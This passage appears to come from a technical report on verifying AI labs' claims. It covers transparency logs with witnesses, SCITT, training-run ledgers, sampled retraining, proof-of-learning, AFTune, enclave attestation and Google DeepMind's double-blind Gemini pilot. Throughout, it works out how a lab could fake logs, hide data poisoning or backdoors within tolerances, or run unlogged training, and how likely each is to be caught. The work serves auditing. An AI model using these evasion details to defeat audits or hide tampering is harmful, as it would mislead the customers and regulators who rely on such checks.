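Suppose verifiers accept a head with countersignatures from at least k of n listed witnesses, and f of the n are dishonest. For a split view, the lab needs k countersignatures on each of two conflicting heads, or 2k in total. An honest witness countersigns only one of the heads, while a dishonest one countersigns both. The lab can therefore get at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f countersignatures, so it needs

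f ≥ 2k − n

To succeed with so few accomplices, the lab has to plan ahead and show each version to only some of the honest witnesses. Once all n witnesses have countersigned the genuine head, no honest witness will countersign an altered version, so the lab needs k dishonest ones.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a planned split | Dishonest witnesses needed for a later edit | Witnesses that can be offline |
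|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 of 15 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 15 of 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

If a log head needs signatures from only eight of 15 witnesses, a lab planning to show different verifiers different versions of the log needs just one dishonest witness. Requiring 12 signatures raises that to nine, but the log then stops producing acceptable heads if four witnesses are offline. Both figures assume that all verifiers use the same witness list. If the customer and the regulator rely on entirely different witnesses, the lab can show each its own version without the help of any dishonest witness.

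The number of witnesses matters less if one organisation controls them all. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers kept by custodians around the world. The post acknowledges that TrustFabric, the Google team that operates them, is the single "reputational unit" behind the network. Requiring 12 of the 15 devices to sign would protect verifiers from a few corrupt custodians, but might not protect them from TrustFabric. The team also runs witnesses in the cloud, and transparency.dev describes its production witness as still being set up.

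Alpay and Başaran use "witness" more loosely. In their hardware benchmarks, the witness is a second graphics card that reproduces a result, and they argue that readers who require its signature are safe from split views unless the devices collude. A matching result from the second card is good evidence that the result is repeatable. But an operator who controls both cards can have both sign two versions of the record, so a witness that protects readers from the operator has to belong to someone else.

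Sigsum (2022), a log for signatures, requires the least trust in its operator. It is designed to remain secure even if an attacker controls the signer's key, the log and its key, and some of the witnesses, up to a set threshold. It relies on the operator only to keep the log available for new entries. An attacker with the signer's key can still sign a false record, but if verifiers accept only logged signatures, the attacker has to log the signature, and the key's owner can find it there.

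### Rekor in late 2026

Rekor is Sigstore's public log of signatures, and a lab that signs its models through Sigstore normally adds an entry to it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains the benefit with a similar log for software written in Go. An attacker who publishes a malicious version can't hide the entry or change it later without detection. Likewise, an employee who signs a false evaluation score in the lab's name leaves a public trace.

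Tampering with a log goes unnoticed unless somebody checks for it. According to the *Threat Model*, an attacker who controls the Rekor server could make expired signatures appear valid, deny that genuine ones exist, or show different logs to different users. Monitors may detect a deletion or a fork, but if the attacker controls them as well, nobody will report it.

Sigstore released a redesigned version of its log, Rekor, in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) lists lower running costs among the benefits and says witnessing will be built in soon. Sigstore enabled witnessing a month later, in version 2.0.1. The new log no longer issues timestamps, so signing software gets them from a separate authority. Sigstore runs a public timestamp authority, but a lab that wants different organizations to run the log and the timestamping can choose another.

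Sigstore planned to move everyone to version 2 but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to signing software, and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will require further changes. Version 2 runs in production for anyone who opts in, and according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company's AICR tool uses it by default. A lab that keeps Sigstore's default settings doesn't get the witnessing built into version 2, although an earlier network of witnesses monitored Sigstore's log. Even with version 2, countersignatures protect only verifiers whose software requires them.

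### The SCITT architecture

The Internet Engineering Task Force has published a general design for services like Rekor, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and was published in June as RFC 9943. Unlike the individual drafts discussed in earlier sections, it has the task force's approval and is on its standards track. The RFC's examples come from software, but the format can hold statements about anything, including evaluation results.

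In SCITT, an *issuer* signs a statement about a product and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof. The lab in the running example could register a statement containing only the digest h5, attach the receipt, and give both to the customer, who could check them offline. When the lab corrected the score to 127, it would register a new statement under the same issuer and subject, so readers could find both statements.

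Birkholz and colleagues require the service to keep a single history but let each implementation choose how, which might be through special hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic proofs. A service must offer inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. The customer therefore can't tell from a receipt alone whether anyone outside the service has checked for a split view, and has to ask about the particular service.

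If someone steals a service's key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is a sensible way to recover, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from deleting inconvenient entries. Issuers can also decline to register a statement, so Birkholz and colleagues advise users not to accept statements without receipts.

### Write-once storage that the operator owns

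Some companies keep logs on *write-once* storage, which refuses to overwrite or delete data before a set date. This stops an employee who can access the database but can't administer the storage system. The lab that owns the storage can still copy the log to a new device, change an entry from 124 to 142, and present the new device as the original. If an independent company holds the storage, the lab would need that company's help to do this. A cheaper solution is for the lab to keep its own storage and send each new head (the hash of the log so far) to an outside witness.

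### Sites that no witness can reach

Some AI systems run where they can't contact a witness, for example because security rules forbid it or because a robot is out of radio range. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes a log format for such systems. Each record has a header of at least 156 bytes, which contains a digest of the record's content and a digest of the previous header. Individual records have no signature because, in the project's measurements, signing took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing the header.

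The draft requires verifiers to report three results separately:

| Question | What the verifier needs | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Are the records consistent with each other? | Only the log | Edits, reordering, gaps in the numbering |
| Is the log complete? | A head stored outside the log | A missing ending or a replaced log |
| Did the log exist at a certain time? | A receipt from an outside witness | A log rebuilt from the beginning |

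In the draft's test data, removing the last of twelve records makes only the second check fail, so one overall "passed" would mislead.

At an isolated site, the owner usually controls that stored head too. Sparysh and Verteletskyi state that the basic level of protection doesn't defend against the owner, who can start a new chain and present the device as new. A security chip that signs the records doesn't solve this, because it will sign any chain. Tying the record numbers to a counter in the chip that can only go up would expose the new start, as long as the verifier trusts the chip and the log stays on that machine.

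If the site later regains contact, the owner can send the latest head to a public log or a timestamping authority and add a record of which entries it covers. Any later change to those entries can then be detected. In the running example, if the lab ran its tests in a sealed room on Monday and published the head on Friday, an edit made on Wednesday would go undetected. Where the rules permit, a visiting inspector could shorten this gap by copying the head by hand each evening, since a SHA-256 digest is only 64 characters long. So far, the project has tried registration only with a simulated service that its own authors ran.

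### When the timing is confidential

A log can disclose confidential information even if it contains only salted digests. Suppose a lab adds an entry to a public log after every test for dangerous abilities. A competitor who sees 40 entries in a week, after months with two or three, might guess that a new model is close to release. If the entries stop, an investor might guess that something went wrong. Birkholz and colleagues warn that comparing a log with other data may reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. PALA-1 is designed to let auditors check records they aren't allowed to read, so anyone with the log can see the times and the components involved without a key.

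The lab can hide its pattern of activity by keeping the detailed log private and publishing on a fixed schedule. Every hour, it draws a new salt s and publishes H(s‖r), where r is the current head of the private log. Outsiders see 24 entries a day whatever the lab is doing. Without the salt, two identical digests in a row would reveal that the lab had added nothing in between. A regulator who receives the salts and the consistency proofs can confirm that the lab only added entries to the private log.

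The lab can still edit a record without leaving a trace until the next hourly entry, so more frequent entries would give it less time to do so. The regulator also has to check that the public log has exactly one entry for each hour. If there were two per hour, the lab could maintain two private histories and open the commitments to whichever one it preferred.

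## Records of a training run

The digest h10 in the lab's manifest identifies the weights the lab tested, but the manifest does not show how the lab made them. If a customer suspects that the model reached 0.62 only because the lab had trained it on the 200 test questions, the customer needs a record of the training run and a way to check that this run produced the weights.

Training is a long series of *steps*. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the record forms a chain.

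### What the log has to contain

Like the record of an evaluation, the record of a training run includes the commit of the code, the digest of the container image, and every setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The lab also has to record the type and number of processors, the training data and their order, the random seeds, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

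Recording the order of the data is hard because ordinary software distributes the examples differently when the number of processors changes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose data order depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The software arranges all the text into one numbered sequence before dividing it among the processors, so anyone who repeats a step on one machine reads the same text in the same order. NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors each turn the same seed into different random numbers, so the software calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position.

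A checkpoint that contains only the weights isn't enough to resume a run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also stores the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the *optimizer*, the part of the program that calculates each adjustment to the weights from running averages of earlier ones. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights of two bytes each, or 3.2 gigabytes. The optimizer's averages add eight bytes per weight, which brings a full checkpoint to about 16 gigabytes. Saving one every 100 steps for 80,957 steps takes about 13 terabytes.

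If the lab also saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, an entry in its training log could look like this:

```
entry       43
previous    h13    digest of entry 42
steps       4,201–4,300
batches     h14    digests of the 100 batches, in order
state       h15    manifest of the full checkpoint after step 4,300
setup       h16    manifest of code, container, settings, seeds, hardware
```

The first entry contains the digest of the starting weights. The last checkpoint includes the weights file whose digest, h10, connects the training log to the evaluation. Because the log is a hash chain, anyone who holds a later log head can detect a change to these batches.

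*Atlas* (2025) extends such a chain to a model's whole life cycle. The companies that process the model run software that signs a description of each file and transformation, then sends the signed description to a transparency log.

### Retraining a sample

The lab can build this chain without doing the training it records. It could secretly train the model on the test questions, invent a series of checkpoints that ends in the resulting weights, list harmless batches between them, and hash everything. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar training ledger, states that its checks cover the integrity of the record but not the correctness of the computation.

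A verifier can test the record by repeating part of the training:

1. The lab finishes the run and gives the verifier the log head.
2. The verifier picks some segments at random.
3. For each segment, the lab hands over both checkpoints and the batches between them. The verifier checks these against the log.
4. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the batches, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

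If the lab fabricated a share s of the segments and the verifier draws k at random, the lab's chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − s)^k. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate that drawing 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated. They tested the method on small networks of up to 500,000 weights, drawing ten segments from each run. By the formula, at most 35% of runs that are 10% fabricated should pass. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, mostly because the draws missed the fabricated part.

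Sampling is much less likely to catch a small change. If a run has 1,000 segments and the lab tampered with one, checking 29 at random gives a 2.9% chance of finding it. The 250 malicious documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a hidden trigger might all fit into one segment. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that a contractor did most of the work it charged for, but weak evidence that nobody planted anything.

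The verifier also has to check that each segment ends with the weights that start the next, and that the last segment ends with the released model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a lab could otherwise log one run honestly and release the model from another. This check requires only the digests, so the verifier can do it for the whole run.

To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues have the lab commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, learn which segments the verifier wants, and delete the other checkpoints. But if the total number of draws is fixed, a lab that has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest deciding independently whether to draw each segment, so that the lab learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

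Xia and colleagues try to choose segments better by using the error and the size of the weight change that the lab reports for every step. In one test, they trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted two false reports and a skipped update. The verifier sampled ten steps, favouring those with unusual figures. It accepted seven and then rejected step 35, where the lab had reported a weight change of zero but the rerun gave about 0.085.

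Whether this saves time depends on the type of cheating. On a smaller model, it cut audit time by 49% when the learning rate was quadrupled at five steps, and by 67% when it was quadrupled at ten. Skipping five updates did not show in the reported figures, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random draws. Xia and colleagues also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the planted cheats, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

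### Why honest reruns differ

A rerun may not match the recorded checkpoint even if everyone is honest, because computers round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   →   100 + 0.4   →   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   →   100 + 0.8   →   101
```

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice. In the second, the small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Python calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6.

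A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Using more GPUs splits the sum differently, and some software times several methods and picks the fastest. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, before any training, on four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predicted words changed. When numbers were stored in 4 bits, 18 times as many words changed as with 16 bits.

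Two machines with different chips can produce different results even when they calculate in the same order. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes differences in order, which software can remove, from differences in how the chips calculate. For example, some hardware computes a × b + c and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition.

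These differences are tiny at first but grow, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. The rerun's digest therefore won't match the recorded one. The verifier can still use digests to confirm that the lab handed over the checkpoints it logged, but has to compare the rerun's weights with those checkpoints numerically.

### What fits inside a tolerance

Nguyen and colleagues measure the gap as

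e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, w′ is the recorded checkpoint at the end, and ŵ is the result of the rerun. The bars stand for distance, so e is the error as a share of how far the weights moved. A forger who records the same checkpoint at both ends gets an error of 1. The verifier accepts errors below a tolerance, which the team set at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest reruns.

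For the image-recognition network, this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the run. In one case the tolerance was 0.65, and a forger who had trained for only 35 of a segment's 50 steps passed with an error of 0.58.

A tolerance also lets an adversary choose among the checkpoints that fall within it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that a distance reduces the weights to one number, so different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold. Xia and colleagues warn that an adversary can accumulate small shifts over many segments while keeping each shift within the tolerance.

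### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of keeping a log of checkpoints and data so that someone else can repeat parts of the training. The log was meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to let a model's owner check training done on hired machines. The method is only useful if faking a log takes about as much computation as the training itself.

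Two papers cited in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) soon showed that false logs could be produced with much less computation. One of them, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), was written by all seven of the original authors and one other. According to *Open Problems*, a sufficient remedy depends on a better mathematical understanding of training.

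In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) shifted the question from how much work the lab did to which data it used. In their *proof-of-training-data*, the lab commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't look for a convenient one later. The verifier then uses the fact that models temporarily fit examples unusually well just after training on them. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the batches listed just before it, it probably didn't come from training on those batches. The method caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

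But a model that also learned from undeclared data can still show this effect for the declared data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the test rarely detects additions for this reason. In their system, the training program writes a signed entry for every step, with digests of the batch and of a compressed summary of the weights. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps during training. The system worked on models with up to 2 billion weights and made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

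Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data tampering at levels that can poison a model, when the tampering is spread evenly over the run. If 250 malicious documents fall into 250 different steps, checking 1% of steps has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of catching at least one. If all 250 fit into one batch and still poison the model, the chance is 1%.

The fast version of the system also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the lab's own machine, and assumes that the lab can't alter or imitate it. The obfuscation is a reasonable obstacle for a research group tempted to exaggerate its results, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it when dealing with a well-funded lab.

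### AFTune: checking a model nobody may see

A verifier normally needs the model's weights to retrain a segment. But many companies pay a provider to train its secret model further on their data, and never receive the resulting weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AFTune for these customers in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. AFTune reruns the training on the provider's premises in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the provider isn't meant to read or change, and the customer learns only the outcome of the check.

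Such an area is usually too small for a whole model, so AFTune divides the work in two directions. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. AFTune groups neighbouring layers and consecutive steps into blocks, for example four layers by eight steps. The provider saves only what crosses the edges of a block:

- the outputs that pass up from one group of layers to the next at every step, and the correction signals that pass back down
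- the weights and optimizer state at the beginning and end of each group of steps

Everything inside a block follows from these boundary states. The provider stores them and sends their digests to the customer.

AFTune flattens each of these large arrays into a single row of numbers, splits the row into chunks, and hashes all the chunks at once on the GPU, because hashing them one after another would delay training. For the largest model tested, a chunk has 4,096 numbers, so an array of 100 million numbers makes about 24,400 chunks. The digest doesn't cover the array's original shape, so the record should state both the shape and the chunk size.

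To check a block, the isolated processor first compares the stored boundary states with their digests. It then recomputes the block and checks that the result matches the stored one within a tolerance. The provider made all these digests, but checking one block also tests its neighbours' states, since each block's output is the next one's input. The chain of checks ends at the customer's own data and a digest of the starting model that the provider published before the contract, neither of which the provider can choose afterwards. The customer should pick which blocks to check only after the provider has sent every digest.

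Jin and colleagues tested four models, two for language and two for images. The table gives their middle setting for 2,048 training examples:

| Model | Ordinary training | With AFTune | Storage | Checking one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 114.9 s | 134.9 s (+17%) | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 s | 76.1 s (+21%) | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 24.1 s | 34.8 s (+44%) | 19.1 GB | 25.6 s |
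| ViT-Large | 6.8 s | 8.9 s (+31%) | 2.9 GB | 15.3 s |

Larger blocks reduced the slowdown for Qwen to 11%. The figures are for a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, Llama's slowdown was 33% and its storage was 206.6 GB.

Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Qwen requires about 100 megabytes of storage per example, so a job with 100,000 examples would require around 10 terabytes. Checking every block is also slow. Llama's 32 layers and 128 steps produce at least 128 blocks. Checking them would take more than an hour and a half of processor time for 76 seconds of training, although many processors can share the work.

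For Llama, Jin and colleagues calculated how likely a customer is to catch a provider that concentrates its cheating in as few blocks as possible:

| Cheating | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
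| Altering 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The run has only 16 blocks where data enter, so the customer must check most of them to reach the 97.8%. In the last row, the cheating affects a single block, so the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks checked.

The commitments themselves don't prove that training occurred, because a provider can hash invented numbers, which only the recomputation would expose. This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who write that the commitments are proof enough for some kinds of cheating, such as skipping the training altogether.

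The team also tested whether an attack could stay within the tolerance. Planting a backdoor by altering the weights took changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, but this comparison doesn't cover the gradual shifts that Xia and colleagues warn about. AFTune can also check individual answers from the finished model. In those checks, the 16-bit format bfloat16 produced rounding errors large enough to hide a manipulated answer, so Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32 bits for them.

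### Training that repeats bit for bit

The tolerance becomes unnecessary if a rerun gives exactly the same bytes. The verifier can then simply compare digests. How much this costs depends on how different the verifier's machine may be:

| System | Where training repeats exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core | Same hardware and arrangement of GPUs | 2% slower |
| Xia and colleagues, 7-billion-weight model | Same type of GPU and same software | 13–50% slower |
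| Rhyner and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, in different arrangements | 12–61% slower at larger input sizes |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | About 5 times slower |

The overheads aren't strictly comparable, because each team measured against a different baseline. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the entire training software for its V4 model deterministic, so deterministic training is practical for at least one leading developer.

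Donaghy and colleagues make every machine add in the same order and match the behavior of the least capable chip. For example, some hardware treats extremely small numbers as zero, so their software does this everywhere. They trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs in about four weeks, and hashed the full state after each step. When failures forced them to restart from an earlier checkpoint, they compared the digests of the repeated steps with the original digests.

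The team has published the data, the checkpoints and a program for repeating any step. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so repeating it on one such GPU would take about 22 minutes, and repeating the whole run would take more than three and a half years. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. Volunteers must cover every step before the final digest proves that the lab trained the model as declared. They would all use the same company's arithmetic library, so a fault in it would appear in every rerun and go unnoticed.

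Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding instead of setting the order of addition. In the example above, a computer that kept four digits would get 100.8 in either order. Numbers stored in 4 bits have so few digits that, for 99.2% of the matrix results the team examined, a GPU's normal 24 bits of precision can hold the exact sum in any order. Their software identifies many of these cases with little computation and recalculates all other results exactly. In tests of 200 steps, an 8-billion-weight model came out identical on NVIDIA and AMD chips.

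### Other data and other runs

Auditors can establish that the declared data produced the model by repeating every training step exactly from known starting weights. They can't rule out other data if they repeat only a sample of the steps or accept small differences in the resulting weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that training examples can sometimes be replaced with different ones that change the weights in almost the same way. A lab could therefore train on the original examples, list the replacements in its log, and still pass the audit.

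A log also cannot show that the lab made no other runs. Nguyen and colleagues' ledger records every attempt a scientist submits and its verdict, but by design it does not record earlier experiments. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes both retraining segments and monitoring computing hardware, so that inspectors would learn of every large run.

A small unlogged run could be enough to mislead the customer. The lab could train one model on the 200 test questions, have it write thousands of similar practice questions, and list those as ordinary training data for the model it sells. Every step of the logged run would still reproduce exactly. Jin and colleagues' baseline put 2,048 examples through an 8-billion-weight model in 63 seconds, so monitoring designed to find large runs would miss the first model's training.

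## Proving that the recorded computation took place

A lab can write 200 answers by hand, mark 142 of them correct and log the transcript without running a model. It can then timestamp the log head and have independent witnesses countersign it. Every digest, signature and inclusion proof will be valid, because none of them depends on where the text came from. Signed API replies don't prove that a model produced the text either.

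The lab can show that the model produced the answers by running the test on hardware that signs a statement about what it ran, by supplying a mathematical proof, or by letting someone who has the weights regenerate the answers.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Model, questions and test code, encrypted | The result, with a signed statement about the software and data behind it | The chip's maker, the software inside, and the people with physical access | Special processors and software review |
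| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, prompt and answer | A proof that the answer follows from those weights | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes of computing per proof |
| Recomputation | Weights, prompt, recorded answer, settings and seed | A match or mismatch, within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the answers | A second run of each answer checked |

### Attestation, step by step

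AFTune repeats training steps in a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, and a lab can run an evaluation in one too. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which code and data the enclave loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
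2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. These digests are the *measurements*.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the enclave's public key and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and checks the random number, which rules out an old report. They then compare the measurements with the values they expect.
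6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts their data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

After the test, the enclave can sign the result together with digests of everything used to produce it. In the running example, the signed statement would contain h10 for the weights, h6 for the questions, a digest of the scoring code, and the score.

A measurement shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. The verifier therefore needs the source code and a way to rebuild it into exactly the same bytes. Someone else can do the rebuilding, and a single honest rebuilder who gets a different digest is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed, so for those the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which it already trusts for the signature.

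The measurements also cover only what the enclave loaded. If the software accepts remote logins, an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the report. Trask and colleagues give this example, but also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own harness or weights, because the digest would no longer match. The enclave would halt only if it kept measuring itself while it ran, which the steps above don't include.

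### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit system that runs inside an enclave. The model's provider and the auditor each check the enclave's report and then send it their files encrypted, so neither sees the other's. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps that code and the model from interfering with the attestation software. The enclave then publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with a signed statement that ties the result to digests of the model, the audit code and the questions.

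The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into memory, the team stored its weights in 4 bits. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the tests on ordinary machines:

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
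| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU. If the 200 answers in the running example averaged 500 tokens each, the enclave would take about 15 hours to generate them, and the GPU about 8 minutes.

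By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, their prototype's enclave cost 48 times as much as GPU inference. They report 21.7 times for the prototype, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. They expect a version on GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

The enclave had little visible effect on the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can move accuracy by two points or more in either direction, enough to explain the differences between the first three columns. The GPU's higher accuracy reflects its more precise weights and a different limit on text length.

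A provider might want to audit the compressed model but sell the full one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a preparatory stage where an enclave compresses the model and signs the digests of both versions. They write that this lets the provider convince others that the audit is a valid approximation for the full model. But the signature shows only that the compressed model came from the full one. The two can still behave differently, as the 7.5-point gap on MMLU suggests.

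In the last stage, customers use the model inside an enclave. The enclave fetches the audit's signed statement from the log, checks the model's digest against it, and stops if they don't match. It signs each reply together with the audit result and the digests of the model and prompt. This would let customers link a reply to an evaluation, which none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered.

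Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, which also runs the cloud. The team suggests repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each verifier can rely on a maker they trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also put the weights and questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

### The double-blind tests of Gemini

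On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested one of its proprietary models inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the tests double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The prompts were hidden to keep them out of future training data, where they would inflate later scores.

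AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that lets each side submit files and approve the other's code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK AISI had tried the approach in 2024, but only with public material. That trial ran GPT-2, an old, freely available model, on five rows of a dataset.

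The 2026 pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, both of which support enclaves. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one side launches the enclave, and the only extra control this gives that side is the ability to switch it off. Both sides check the measurements and upload their files, and the code runs only after both have approved it.

Each side may also want to hide part of its code. Trask and colleagues propose that hidden code may call only functions on an agreed public list, such as one that adds two arrays. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave. A tool automatically checks that the hidden code calls only listed functions, so the other side doesn't need to read it.

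Gemini didn't meet this condition because it relies on proprietary functions, which the team judged would take too much engineering work to replace for the pilot. AVERI therefore couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the list, and it knew this when it accepted the arrangement. The attestation identified the software in the enclave, but the evaluators didn't know everything that software did.

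Trask and colleagues disclose two more gaps. First, the source code of the enclave's operating system is open and Google publishes the expected measurements, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because the build process takes private signing keys as an input. Second, Google's services sign and verify the attestation report, so Google took part in the verification as well as owning the model and running the cloud.

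Isaac and colleagues write that the system can cryptographically verify that both sides' assets remain private. The technical report supports the weaker claim that Google couldn't read the prompts as long as Google's uninspected code and verification service worked as promised. This is still better than an ordinary API, where the model's owner receives every prompt in plain text.

The pilot also protected secrecy more than it strengthened the record of the test. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the hardware attestation doesn't cover the grades. The report contains no scores and no hash of the weights that could link the tested model to the one customers use.

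The report puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than from the pilot. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Model size is another obstacle, because Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU, whereas the largest models have weights of several terabytes. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a research meeting on verifying AI development, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running such models at scale.

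### A signed bundle for each answer

An attested audit can produce one statement for a whole test, but someone may later dispute a single answer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a record for such disputes. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals, and keeps the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't write for the model. A rejected applicant can appeal to an auditor, who needs to know that the agency used the approved model on the proposal as submitted. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle:

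```
original      digest of the submitted file
canonical     digest of the text after cleaning
input         digest of instructions, scoring guide and cleaned text
output        the evaluation, with its digest
measurement   digest covering software, weights, scoring guide
              and prompt template
report        the chip's signed attestation report
time          token from a timestamping authority
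signature     made with a key generated inside this enclave
```

The single signature ties these parts together, so nobody can attach the evaluation of one proposal to another or change a score afterwards. An AI lab could make the same kind of bundle for each of its 200 test questions.

The agency also publishes a signed list of the approved digests in a transparency log when it adopts its policy. An auditor compares the measurement in the bundle with this list, and the two won't match if the model or scoring guide is different. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, warning that an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest.

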